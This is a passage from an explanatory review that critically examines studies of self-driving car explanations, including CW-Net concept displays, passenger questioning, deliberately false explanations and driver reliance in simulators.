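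### How much the road tests can support

The preprint reports that the road tests involved "an experienced safety driver" but does not give the number of runs for any of the three situations. The tests therefore cannot provide an identification accuracy or even a rough success rate.

Kenny and colleagues also present these as notable situations in which the explanations helped. They don't report how often the display was uninformative, or how often it led the driver to doubt a correct diagnosis. The classifier produced many false alarms on held-out scenes, so it probably gave some misleading readings on the road too. The researchers later tested the explanations online with larger groups, but those participants were not driving.

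Tomov describes the planner as an earlier experimental version with "notable gaps", which made it useful for showing what explanations can reveal. With a more mature planner, a driver would probably have fewer failures to diagnose, and perhaps stranger ones. Tomov also mentions public roads around Las Vegas, but The Rundown reports that a person was driving the car manually when the team made its recordings there.

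Unlike ordinary drivers, the driver had help from an engineer and a researcher who rode in the car. The researcher directed the testing, and the team could stop to move a cone and try again. According to The Rundown, the project's web page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested on one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios. The page also says that drivers needed time to interpret the percentages, and that a display in a production car would have to avoid distracting them.

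## Whether CW-Net's explanations help experts and the public

The road tests could only show whether CW-Net's explanations helped one experienced safety driver, so Kenny and colleagues also showed them to people online. Their 2024 preprint reports a study of 120 people. The paper published in *Nature* includes two online studies, of 39 and 99 people, according to The Rundown. The explanations helped in all three studies, but the preprint measured whether people rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the reported gains in the published studies are mainly in predicting what the car would do. People can do well on either measure without being able to name the true cause.

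### Diagnosis, prediction and spotting flawed reasoning

An onlooker who sees the car stop beside the traffic cone might ask why it stopped, whether it will stop there again, or whether its planner is working properly. Only the first question calls for a diagnosis.

Someone who has twice watched the car stop at the cone can predict a third stop even if they wrongly blame the cone. A prediction tests a diagnosis only when other diagnoses would lead to different predictions, as in the second row below.

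| Next run | Prediction if the cone is to blame | Prediction if the planner wrongly registers a stopped vehicle there |
|---|---|---|
| Cone in place | The car stops | The car stops |
| Cone removed | The car drives on | The car stops |

Even then, a person who thinks the road surface is causing the car's error would also predict that the car would stop without the cone, and would get full marks.

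The display can also improve predictions without improving diagnosis. In the road tests, the car tended to slow down when the reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50%. A participant could learn to expect braking when this number rises, without ever checking whether there is a vehicle ahead. They would predict just as well if the label said "signal A". Giving one group the same percentages with meaningless labels would show how much the concept names contribute.

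Judging whether the planner's reasoning is flawed is a separate task from predicting what the car will do or identifying the fault. In the cyclist tests, anyone who predicted a safe stop was right every time, although the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. Someone who noticed the near-zero "close to cyclist" reading could correctly conclude that something was wrong with the planner without being able to say what. Someone who distrusts every decision the planner makes would also be right here, so a fair test needs to include some decisions that the planner made for good reasons.

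### Rejecting the driver's first guess

The preprint's study recreated the main events involving the pick-up area, the cone and the cyclist, and put participants in the driver's position. One group received CW-Net's explanation of each situation. The control group received a generic explanation, meant to give them a similar amount to take in. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief about the car.

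The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations (standard deviation 1.63) and 5.46 with the generic ones (standard deviation 0.89). Kenny and colleagues report an effect size of 1.58 standard deviations (p < .001) but no confidence intervals. If the two groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval is about 1.6 to 2.6 rating points for the difference and about 1.2 to 2.0 for the effect size, which is large even at the lower end.

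Participants who saw the explanations also disagreed with each other more, with ratings nearly twice as spread out as the control group's. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, as is common for such questions, an average of 3.37 is only slightly below the midpoint. Many participants probably began to doubt the driver's diagnosis without rejecting it outright, and some still agreed with it.

The study counted an answer as better if the participant agreed less with a belief that the researchers considered false. This is a stricter measure than asking participants how well they felt they understood, because the researchers had investigated what the car was doing. But it only tests whether participants rejected one wrong cause. A participant who decided that the cone was irrelevant and the brakes were broken would have done as well as one who suspected the planner, so the study does not show how often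 participants identified the correct cause.

The scoring is also less clear for the cyclist than for the cone, because the driver's first guess about the cyclist was half right. The car had responded to the cyclist, but the planner had not. Disagreeing with the statement would therefore be correct only if it referred to the planner, so the reliability of the result for that scene depends on the statement's wording.

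A more serious problem is that the driver's first guess was wrong in all three situations. An explanation that merely made people doubt the driver would have produced the same pattern of ratings. The study needed some situations in which the driver was right, to show whether people with CW-Net's explanations could tell correct guesses from wrong ones.

The control text gave people no particular reason to abandon the driver's view, whereas CW-Net's explanation gave a specific alternative. Participants could have lowered their ratings by accepting that alternative, much as most people in the barrel survey accepted whichever cause they read.

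There is some evidence that an explanation did not have to be true to change people's minds. In a fourth scene, which the researchers dropped, the explanation named the wrong cause and still shifted people's ratings. This is a single scene, and the ratings do not show whether people believed the stated cause or only became less sure of the driver's. Still, the large effect in the other three scenes could reflect how persuasive the explanations were as much as how well people understood the planner.

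### The experts and the lay participants

The Rundown reports that the first of the published studies had 39 participants, nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, says experts and lay people watched recordings of the car with varying amounts of information about its concepts. It reports that the explanations helped them understand why the car behaved as it did and predict its next reaction.

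The first of those outcomes may be diagnosis, depending on how the researchers defined a correct answer, which Centrum.cz does not explain. The study may have measured identification accuracy, or only whether people felt they understood. If a correct answer was the concept with the highest percentage, the study would mostly have tested whether people could read the display.

The nine experts work for the company that developed the planner, which could affect the result in either direction. They may already have known about the planner's gaps, such as its lack of information on cyclists, in which case the explanations would have added less. They may also have been better than the public at interpreting a reading of 35%. An engineer from a different company would have neither advantage.

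Nine people is also a very small sample. Even if all nine had answered a question correctly, the true share among similar experts could be as low as 66%. A simple comparison of nine experts with 30 other people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.1 standard deviations. Similar improvements in the two groups would therefore be weak evidence that they benefited equally. Comparing each person's answers with and without the concepts would be more sensitive, but it would not make nine colleagues more representative of experts in general.

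The other published study tested situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what is going on around the car and what is likely to happen next. It compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, using answers from 99 participants who had passed attention checks. Those who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events. MIT News calls the improvement in the online studies significant but does not give its size. A statistically significant improvement could mean that the explanations corrected one prediction in 50 or one in three.

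Showing the control group speed and steering is a better comparison than showing it no information, because it also has something relevant to look at. But speed and steering describe what the car is doing now, while the concept readings describe the path it is about to take, so some of the benefit may come from getting information earlier. A more demanding comparison would show the control group the green line that marks the planned path. If the line ends just in front of the bonnet, people can predict a stop without knowing anything about concepts.

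A person was driving the car in the Las Vegas recordings, so it matters whether participants' predictions were checked against the planner's behaviour or the driver's. MIT News describes the experiments as simulation studies based on real driving situations, which suggests that the researchers ran the planner on the recorded scenes and that the correct prediction was what the planner chose in the simulation. If the correct prediction was instead what the car did in the recording, participants were predicting a human driver, whose behaviour the planner's concepts could not have caused. A high reading for "approaching stopped vehicle" just before the driver braked would then show only that the planner and the driver had responded to the same thing.

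No account of the published studies mentions a measure of reliance or a condition with deliberately false explanations. People watching a recording cannot take over the car, although researchers could ask them when they would. The Rundown describes the practical value of CW-Net as "better calibrated trust", but better predictions are not evidence of that, because a participant might predict a phantom stop correctly and still leave the automation on in traffic, where the stop could cause a crash.

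The Rundown also notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes, or whether people understand a reading early enough to intervene reliably. The road tests give some reason for doubt, since the safety driver needed a series of tests before reacting to the low cyclist reading, and a driver on a public road may meet that cyclist only once.

### Surprising scenes and the average benefit

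Centrum.cz reports that the explanations helped most when the car's behaviour contradicted people's first intuition. This is plausible, since people whose first guess is right need little correction. The pattern also partly reflects how much room there is for improvement. If 90% of people understand a scene unaided, an explanation can raise that figure by at most 10 percentage points, compared with 80 if only 20% do.

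The average benefit in an experiment therefore depends on which scenes the researchers choose. If a share $q$ of the scenes are surprising, and the explanations raise accuracy by $g_s$ in surprising scenes and $g_o$ in ordinary ones, then

$$\text{average gain}=q\,g_s+(1-q)\,g_o.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that explanations raise accuracy from 20% to 60% in surprising scenes and from 90% to 92% in ordinary ones. In an experiment where half the scenes are surprising, the average gain is 21 points. If only 2% of scenes are surprising, which may be closer to everyday driving, the average gain is about 3 points.

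Suppose the display is misleading in a tenth of the ordinary scenes, and accuracy in that tenth falls from 90% to 50% because people abandon a correct first guess.

| Share of surprising scenes | Average gain if the display never misleads | Average gain if it misleads in a tenth of ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 points | 19 points |
| 2% | 3 points | −1 point |

The misleading readings hardly affect the result of the experiment with many surprises, but in everyday driving they turn a small benefit into a small loss. This is a practical concern because CW-Net often raises false alarms, although a false alarm does harm only if it changes what somebody believes.

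The scenes in the preprint were more heavily selected than this example assumes, because in every one the driver was wrong and the display was useful. Showing them to 120 other people is a reasonable way to test whether the driver's reaction was unusual, but it cannot show how often the display would help in scenes that were not picked in advance.

Researchers have good reasons to include many surprising scenes. People don't need help to understand why a car stopped at a red light, and a random sample of driving might contain hours of footage without a failure. To avoid a misleading average, researchers can report surprising and ordinary scenes separately and include surprising scenes in which the display is wrong.

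Researchers also need a fair way to decide which scenes count as surprising. If they pick the scenes in which the group without explanations did worst, that group will have done badly in some of them by chance. The group with explanations would then appear to do better even if the explanations were useless. Researchers could avoid this by asking a separate group to predict the car's behaviour and using that group's mistakes to classify the scenes.

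### Letting passengers ask the questions

CW-Net's display gives everyone the same concepts, whatever they want to know. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, started from passengers' questions. In their first study, 17 licensed drivers in a laboratory watched six 30-second videos filmed through a windscreen. Two were uneventful, two showed near-crashes and two showed crashes. The researchers told participants they were passengers in a fully autonomous vehicle and could not take over.

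After each video, participants could question the car in a chat window. A researcher secretly wrote the replies, using experts' notes on the video. When the notes didn't contain an answer, the researcher admitted not knowing. Participants asked more than 300 questions, about three per video. They tried to diagnose the car's condition and behaviour, challenged its decisions after incidents, and asked what autonomous vehicles can do in general. They also answered a short quiz on each video, but the researchers used it only to check attention and comprehension of the task, so this study did not measure how well people understood the car.

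The second study did. It compared four conditions with a total of 83 participants:

- The baseline group watched the driving without any explanation.
- The static group also read a text describing and justifying the car's decisions.
- The question-and-answer group could ask questions but received no such text.
- The combined group read the text and could then ask questions.

Molaei and colleagues developed their own test of how well participants understood the car's decisions. The combined group did better on it than both the baseline group and the group that could only ask questions.

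This is evidence that explanatory text with follow-up questions helps, but it does not isolate the value of the questions. That requires comparing the combined group with the static group, and the researchers do not claim an advantage for the combined group in their summary of the results. The text may have produced most of the benefit, but with only about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the questions.

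Questions alone may have been less helpful partly because people have to know what to ask, and a short text gives them something to ask about. In the barrel survey, none of the participants who had not read about hacking suggested it as a cause, so they would probably not have asked the car whether it had been hacked.

The test cannot have measured identification accuracy in this report's sense, because no automated system was driving. The videos came from a large study of ordinary human drivers. In one crash described in the experts' notes, the driver looked away to search the glove compartment, then turned too sharply and ran over the kerb. In a near-crash, the driver began turning into a car park without noticing a pedestrian. The experts had recorded the true causes, which were human errors, but the participants believed that software was driving.

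Participants could still be right or wrong about the events, such as whether a pedestrian was crossing or whether the car braked late. But no answer about the car's perception software or planner could be true, and no text justifying "the AI's" decision could be faithful, because no AI had made one. In the CW-Net preprint, by contrast, a real planner produced the behaviour, but participants only had to judge one wrong account of it.

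Neither passenger study tested reliance on the vehicle, which participants could not control. Molaei and colleagues argue that explanations should go beyond justifying the car's decisions and persuading passengers that they were correct. Their first study also shows that a question-and-answer system used for diagnosis needs to be able to answer "I don't know", as the researcher behind the chat could. A car would more likely use a language model, and Molaei and colleagues note that there is little evidence on how well such systems handle questions that go beyond the information they receive.

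## Wrong explanations and vague ones

A car that explains itself will sometimes give a false explanation. Most of the experiments described so far used only true explanations or did not report the false ones separately. Two studies with simulated cars examined false explanations. One paired true and false explanations with identical driving, and the other compared detailed explanations, which let passengers notice the car's mistakes, with vague ones that hid them. The studies measured comfort, anxiety, confidence in the car and what people said they wanted to do, but neither asked participants to identify a fault.

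### Identical driving with true and false explanations

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) reports the study of 232 people mentioned earlier. Participants lived in the United States, and many were probably students, since their average age was under 24 and the researchers recruited partly through a university. They watched 10- to 30-second videos of a simulated self-driving car in scenes ranging from parallel parking to stopping for a pedestrian who jumps into the road.

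Each participant saw nine scenes three times each. The car drove identically every time, but the explanation changed. It appeared on the dashboard and a synthetic voice read it aloud. For a car that brakes for a pedestrian, the three versions were:

| Version | Explanation |
|---|---|
| True | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." |
| Wrong reason | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
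| Wrong action and wrong reason | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |

The researchers left out the fourth combination, a wrong action with a true reason, because they thought a real car was unlikely to produce it.

After each video, participants rated from 0 to 10 how comfortable they would feel relying on the car in that situation, how satisfied they were with the explanation, and how confident they were in the car's driving ability. They also chose whether they would rely on the car or take control. The researchers started with 27 scenes but dropped three in which they found the car had driven imperfectly, for example by speeding.

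| Outcome | True | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason | Effect of wrong reason | Effect of wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 | −1.08 | −1.85 |
| Chose to rely on the car | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% | −11.9 points | −20.0 points |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 | −3.24 | −4.16 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 | −1.46 | −2.29 |

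The effects come from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between scenes, so they don't exactly match the differences between the averages. All are significant (p < .001). The published standard errors imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. A wrong reason therefore lowered satisfaction by about 1.3 standard deviations and confidence in the driving by about 0.6.

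The sharp fall in satisfaction suggests that most people noticed the false reasons. They only had to look at the road to see that the "cyclist" in the explanation was a pedestrian. Kaufman and colleagues argue that this sets driving apart from fields such as medical diagnosis, where spotting a false explanation takes expertise. But the experiment also made the errors easy to spot. Participants saw the same scene with three different explanations, two of them false, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that the repetition may have affected the ratings. A passenger who hears one false reason during an hour's drive could easily miss it.

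Every video had an explanation, so the study can't show whether a false explanation is worse than none. The researchers still suggest that manufacturers install explanation systems only when confident of their accuracy, or perhaps not at all.

### Harm, difficulty, trust and expertise

After each video with a true explanation, participants also rated the risk of harm and how difficult the situation would be to drive in. The two ratings were strongly correlated (r = 0.69), but the share of people choosing to rely on the car was about 7 percentage points lower for each extra point of harm and 6 points higher for each extra point of difficulty. Each extra point of harm also lowered comfort by 0.43 points and confidence by 0.22. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people hand over a very hard manoeuvre when they doubt their own skill, but want control when a malfunction could hurt someone.

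Harm and difficulty also seemed to change how much a wrong reason reduced comfort. The loss was 0.43 points smaller for each extra point of harm and 0.26 points larger for each extra point of difficulty. Neither pattern appeared for comfort when the stated action was wrong too. These results are hard to trust, because the analysis used one average harm rating for each of only 24 scenes, and each scene had its own false reason. The false reasons may have been less jarring in the more dangerous scenes.

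People who initially trusted automated vehicles more gave higher ratings throughout. Trust correlated at 0.52 with comfort, 0.51 with confidence in the driving, 0.49 with satisfaction and 0.30 with choosing to rely on the car. Expertise correlated at 0.35 to 0.38 with the first three. But participants rated their own expertise, and the researchers averaged each person's answers over true and false explanations, so these correlations don't show whether people who know more about these cars are better at catching errors or react to them differently.

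Participants' overall trust in automated vehicles did not fall significantly over the session. The only answer that changed significantly was their agreement that they understood why an automated vehicle makes its decisions, which fell (p < .001). That lower rating may have been accurate, since two-thirds of the explanations in the session were false.

### Why confidence in the driving fell

The drop in confidence surprised the researchers, because the car drove just as well with a false explanation as with a true one. This is the study's most important result for diagnosis. Someone who rates the driving lower after hearing a false reason is in effect attributing a fault to the driving software, and may or may not be right.

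People who rate the driving lower because an explanation was wrong may be blaming the wrong component. Suppose perception correctly reports a pedestrian, but a separate program that turns the report into a sentence writes "cyclist". The fault is in that program, and the driving is unaffected.

They may instead be drawing a reasonable conclusion about perception. If the explanation is generated from the same list of objects that the planner uses, "cyclist" suggests that the car mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist. It still braked, because it should brake for either. But cyclists move faster than pedestrians, so the same mistake could lead the car to predict a pedestrian's path wrongly next time. A short clip that ends well is only weak evidence that this won't happen.

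The two readings differ on whether false explanations are more common in cars with poor perception. Let $b$ be the probability that a participant gives to poor perception before hearing the explanation. Let $f_p$ be the probability of a false explanation if perception is poor, and $f_g$ the probability if it is good. After one false explanation, the probability of poor perception should be

$$\frac{b f_p}{b f_p+(1-b)f_g}.$$

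With invented values of $b=0.2$, $f_p=0.5$ and $f_g=0.1$, the probability rises from 20% to 56%. If the explanation program errs independently of perception, $f_p$ and $f_g$ are equal and the probability stays at 20%. An engineer could find out which case applies to a particular car, but participants had to guess.

We can't tell from the experiment whether participants correctly guessed where the error arose. The researchers wrote the false explanations themselves, so no perception system had made a mistake, and none of the reported questions asked participants for their guess.

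An explanation that names the wrong action suggests a different kind of fault. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist would not make a car announce that it is merging right while it brakes. The explanation program could be at fault, or another system may have overruled the planner, as in the CW-Net cyclist tests.

Participants seem to have treated a wrong action as a sign of bad driving. Adding a wrong action to a wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by 0.83 points and satisfaction with the explanation by 0.93. The wrong reason alone had lowered confidence less than half as much as satisfaction. The gap between the two drops may have narrowed partly because satisfaction was already low and had less room to fall.

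Confidence was a further 0.45 points lower when the announced action would have caused a crash if carried out (p < .05). This is consistent with participants taking the announcement as the car's real intention, but a description of a dangerous manoeuvre might unsettle people whatever they think produced it.

Further experiments could separate the two readings:

| Change to the experiment | Result if people blame the driving for the explainer's fault | Result if people infer poor perception |
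|---|---|---|
| Tell one group that the explanation program has its own camera and no connection to the driving software | Confidence in the driving falls as much as before | Confidence falls much less |
| Show a box correctly labelled "pedestrian" on the display while the text names a cyclist | Confidence falls as much as before | Confidence falls less, because the display shows that perception was right |
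| After the "cyclist" error, ask about confidence in other situations | Confidence falls about equally everywhere | Confidence falls most where the car has to recognise people and cyclists |

A more direct test would introduce some errors in perception and others only in the text, give participants enough information to tell them apart, and measure how accurately they identify the component at fault.

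The answer would affect how a car should present its explanations. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the explanation system and the driving system, to reassure passengers that the car can still drive well when an explanation is wrong. They add that separate indicators could mislead people if the two systems are connected. In that case, the reassurance could lead a passenger to abandon a correct diagnosis.

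### Explanations that expose errors or hide them

At least some passengers seem to connect a false explanation with a particular weakness in perception. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) gave 39 people three rides in a simulated Level 4 car in virtual reality. On one ride, half the explanations contained errors, such as the claim that a green traffic light was switched off. One passenger wrote afterwards that they would have wanted more control "particularly at traffic lights", because they could tell better than the car whether a light was working. Another trusted the car's judgement less because it had misidentified the vehicles around it.

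The explanations started with a decision tree, a model that makes a prediction through a series of simple tests. The researchers had trained the tree on labelled driving data to predict the car's next action from a description of its surroundings. If the prediction matched what the car did in the simulator, the program traced the tests behind it and scored each feature of the scene by its contribution. It put the highest-scoring features into a template, producing sentences such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane." If the prediction was wrong, the program used fixed rules and the simulator's record of the scene instead.

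The score is a SHAP value, which measures how much the model's output changes, on average, when a feature is added to what the model already knows. For a set $F$ of $N$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr],$$

where $f(S)$ is the tree's output when it knows only the features in $S$.

As an invented example, suppose the tree puts the chance of stopping at 10% with no information, 70% given only a cyclist ahead, 60% given only a red light, and 90% given both. The cyclist adds 60 points when added first and 30 when added second, so its score is the average, 45. The red light adds 50 or 20, so its score is 35. With a threshold of 40, the explanation would include the cyclist and leave out the red light, even though the light alone would have been a good reason to stop.

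The program checked the tree's predictions against the car's actions, which implies that the tree was not driving the car. The explanations therefore show why the tree predicts a stop, which may not be why the car stopped.

The researchers then edited some of the wording and timing, and created three kinds of ride:

- On the vague ride, traffic lights became "traffic signs", pedestrians became "road users", and everything else that moved became a "vehicle". No perception errors were visible in the explanations.
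- On the specific ride with few errors, one of the 22 explanations was wrong and called a car a van. The researchers based this rate, about 5%, on published error rates for software that classifies road users and traffic lights.
- On the specific ride with many errors, 12 of the 24 explanations were wrong. The researchers chose this unrealistic rate because they expected it to be high enough to affect people's behaviour.

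As in the study by Kaufman and colleagues, the errors existed only in the explanations and did not affect the driving, but Omeiza and colleagues meant them to represent mistakes by the perception system.

### Safety, anxiety and the wish to take over

During each ride, passengers pressed a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. Afterwards, they rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how safe and how anxious they had felt, and how strongly they agreed that they had felt like taking over. The table gives averages.

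| Ride | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, few errors | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
| Specific, many errors | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Perceived safety was almost the same on the vague ride and the specific ride with few errors, although the researchers had expected people to feel safest with vague explanations, which hid the errors. An earlier version of the paper, *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024), claimed that passengers felt safer with the specific explanations when errors were few. The published version correctly describes that difference of 0.04 points as statistically insignificant.

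Frequent errors had a clearer effect. Passengers were more anxious on the ride with many errors than on the ride with vague explanations (p = .003) or the ride with few errors (p = .01). They also felt less safe than on the ride with few errors. The paper reports p = .017 for that comparison, the same as for the overall test of all three rides, which may be a copying mistake. Recalculating it from the published average ranks gives about .03, so the difference is still significant.

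The evidence on wanting to take over is weaker. Omeiza and colleagues report a significant difference only between the vague ride and the ride with many errors, again with p = .017. They describe this p-value as corrected for three comparisons, but the calculation that reproduces their corrected results for anxiety gives .017 before correction and about .05 after.

*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023), a conference paper on two of the same three rides, reports that passengers felt more inclined to take over on the specific ride with few errors than on the vague one (p = .037). Correcting for three comparisons would raise the p-value to .11. The two papers give the same averages for these rides, so the conference paper is not independent support.

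Passengers took the rides in varying orders, but each kind of explanation had its own route through the simulated town, so a more stressful junction on one route could have affected the ratings. The vague ride was also longer, at 330 seconds compared with 256 and 274. Passengers pressed the button about 0.4 times a minute on the vague ride and on the ride with few errors, and about 1.1 times a minute on the ride with many. Kaufman and colleagues showed the same drive with every explanation, so their study gives stronger evidence that the errors themselves changed people's ratings.

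The researchers did not observe reliance in either experiment. The participants who watched videos only said whether they would take control, and the passengers in the simulator had no way to do so. Comfort and stated preferences are not the same as reliance. Other experiments have tested what people do when an in-car assistant gives inaccurate advice.

### How many passengers noticed the errors

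The researchers classed comments from 25 of the 39 passengers as calling the explanations implausible after the ride with many errors, compared with only three after the ride with specific explanations and few errors. So most passengers noticed that something was wrong without being asked directly, and some of the other 14 may have noticed without mentioning it. These comments don't measure how well passengers diagnosed the fault, because a passenger could find an explanation implausible without knowing whether perception or the explanation program was at fault.

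The button presses could have provided a better measure. Passengers pressed the button an average of 4.9 times on the ride with 12 false explanations. If every press had marked a different false explanation, passengers would have caught about 41%. But they also pressed it when the driving worried them, and the paper gives only totals. Matching the presses to the times of the explanations would show which false explanations passengers caught.

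False explanations may also have made passengers watch the road more closely. One passenger wrote that they wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to check that the car was making the right decisions. The researchers compared each passenger's gaze with that of a researcher who concentrated on the lane ahead and the road users named in the explanations. On average, passengers' gaze was closest to the researcher's on the ride with many errors. However, the paper's discussion describes the opposite pattern, and the rides took different routes, which could also have affected where people looked.

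### What vague explanations hide

A specific explanation can expose a perception error because the passenger can compare it with what they see. If the explanation is "van ahead" but the passenger sees a car, something has gone wrong. "Vehicle ahead" would not reveal the error because it describes both a van and a car. An explanation can help reveal a perception error only if the system would have worded it differently after perceiving the scene correctly.

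The rules for vague wording would not hide every error, however. The table applies them to three of the mistakes in the study.

| On the road | What the software reports | Specific wording | Vague wording | Can the passenger spot the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car | A van | "Van" | "Vehicle" | Only with specific wording |
| A green light | A light that is switched off | "Traffic light is switched off" | "Traffic sign" | Only with specific wording |
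| A pedestrian | A cyclist | "Cyclist" | "Vehicle" | With either wording |

In the last case, correct perception would have produced "road user", so "vehicle" reveals the mistake. The researchers avoided this by editing the explanations on the vague ride so that no errors showed. A real car could not detect which of its reports were wrong, so it would need even vaguer categories to hide such a mistake.

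Misidentifying a car as a van is usually harmless, but software that classifies a green light as switched off might make the same mistake with a red one. Vague wording hides both errors, so the passenger has no reason to be more careful at the next set of lights.

Vague explanations can also create unwarranted confidence in the car. One passenger wrote that general words such as "vehicle" made the car seem to understand its surroundings better, because the explanations were correct. But they were correct because they were so general, and they could not show how well the car's perception worked.

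Vague explanations can hide real faults, but they can also make passengers suspect faults that don't exist. One passenger doubted the car's correct decisions because it mentioned only "traffic signs" and never the colour of the lights. Passengers called the vague explanations implausible in five comments, although the explanations contained no visible perception errors, and unintelligible in six.

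Specific explanations let people catch errors, but they make passengers less comfortable when errors are frequent. With one error in 22 explanations, passengers felt about as safe and as calm as they did with vague wording, although a study of 39 people could have missed a small difference. Anxiety clearly rose when half the explanations were wrong. If a real car's perception system were wrong that often, passengers would have good reason to be anxious, and calming them with vaguer wording would only hide the problem.

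Even if frequent errors came only from the explanation program, fixing the program would be better than making its explanations vague. The argument for vague wording would be stronger in that case, because specific explanations would alarm passengers about a car that perceives the road correctly. But vague wording would also remove the true details that help passengers notice real perception errors.

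How much detail to give also depends on what the person can do with it. A Level 4 passenger, who can't take over, may prefer a short explanation during the ride. Omeiza and colleagues recommend adapting explanations to different people's needs, and note that developers could use logs of explanations, matched to the driving scenes, to improve perception. A car could give its passengers vaguer explanations and still store the specific ones for developers, and show them to any passenger who later asks about an unexpected stop.

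## Reliance on a car that explains itself

Other researchers have measured reliance directly by putting people in a driving simulator with a working steering wheel and recording what they did when the car, or the information it gave them, was wrong.

### An assistant that is sometimes wrong

In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) tested 30 people in a simulated Level 3 car. A humanoid robot rode with them, announced events on the road and sometimes asked them to take over, for example in fog or at roadworks. The robot gave 15 of the drivers only true information, while one in three pieces of information it gave the other 15 was false.

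Everyone completed two drives of about seven minutes. In the first, the robot gave the "what" and the "why" together. In the second, it gave only the "what", and drivers could ask for more information up to twice per event. The researchers measured how often drivers obeyed the takeover requests and how quickly they took over. They did not test whether drivers could name the true cause of a request.

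Drivers with the inaccurate robot obeyed fewer requests than those with the accurate one when they had to ask for reasons (p = .035), but the two groups did not differ significantly when they received all the reasons at once (p = .63). Taylor and colleagues conclude that giving all the reasons at once made it harder for drivers to match their trust to the robot's accuracy, which can lead to over-reliance.

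Drivers may rely on a car that explains itself because the explanation makes its requests sound justified. A driver who hears only "please take over" has to look for a reason, and may refuse if the road seems clear. If the car adds that its sensors have detected fog, the driver may obey without checking.

### Nine refusals

The evidence for over-reliance is weak, however, because drivers refused only nine of 240 requests. The paper doesn't report refusals by group, but the total and the test statistics suggest the following numbers of obeyed requests.

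| | Reasons all at once (first drive) | Reasons on demand (second drive) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate robot | 58 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Inaccurate robot | 57 of 60 | 56 of 60 |

On these figures, drivers with the inaccurate robot obeyed one more request when they got the reasons all at once. Most of the difference comes from drivers with the accurate robot, who refused two requests in the first drive and none in the second.

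The significant result compares four refusals in one group with none in the other. The researchers' test relies on an approximation that works poorly when nearly everyone has the same score, and here 26 of the 30 drivers obeyed every request in that drive. An exact calculation gives a p-value of about .10. The researchers' conclusion also requires a test of whether the robot's accuracy affected compliance more in one drive than in the other, but they did not report one.

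All drivers received the full explanations first. By the second drive, those with the inaccurate robot had already heard several false statements, so they may have become more sceptical regardless of the format of the explanations. Taylor and colleagues chose this order so that drivers would know what they could ask for, and they acknowledge that it could have affected the results.

It is also unclear whether obeying was a mistake. The car asked for help when it reached its limits, so the requests may all have been justified, even when the robot said something false about the scene. In that case, the drivers who refused were under-relying on the robot, and the full explanations did no harm. Refusing also did no harm, because the car then avoided the obstacle by itself. To measure over-reliance, the study would have needed some requests that drivers ought to refuse, as experiments outside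 driving have included advice that people ought to reject.

Obeying a takeover request is an ambiguous sign of trust. A driver may take the wheel because they believe the robot, or because they think the whole car is unreliable and would rather steer.

The takeover times suggest that drivers did respond to the false information. Those with the inaccurate robot took an average of 2.45 seconds to take over, compared with 1.54 seconds for those with the accurate one (p = .037), and the format made no significant difference. Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers used the extra time to check the road for confirmation, which would mean they were not accepting the full explanations blindly. But the delay has a drawback, since a car at 90 km/h travels about 23 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds.

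*The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents*, by Zang and Jeon, reports a similar experiment with 27 young drivers. A reliable assistant was associated with better situation awareness and less effort, which fits the idea that drivers have more to check when the assistant is unreliable.

Drivers' own ratings would have shown little of this. They rated the inaccurate robot 4.87 out of 7 for accuracy and the accurate one 5.73, and their overall trust in the two did not differ significantly.

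### Trust after an unexplained failure

Both robots gave information whenever they drove, so the experiment can't show what drivers do without an explanation. *How Can I Trust You* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) provides a baseline. Its 40 drivers used a simulated Level 3 system on a motorway and could watch YouTube videos on a tablet. In the last of three drives, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive, and nobody told the drivers why.

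Drivers rated their current trust in the system from 1 to 7 eight times during each drive. After the first swerve, trust fell by an average of 31% in the early group and 35% in the late group, not a significant difference. The researchers followed the recovery in the 20 drivers whose car failed early. Trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended and continued to rise over the next two ratings. The researchers describe it as fully recovered by the end.

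Eye-tracking glasses recorded how much the drivers watched the road. The drivers watched it more after the first swerve, then returned to their videos, and by the end were watching it about as much as at the start. Their monitoring seems to have returned to normal sooner than their trust, but the researchers measured monitoring in one-minute blocks and trust at single moments, so they could not establish whether the two recovered at different speeds.

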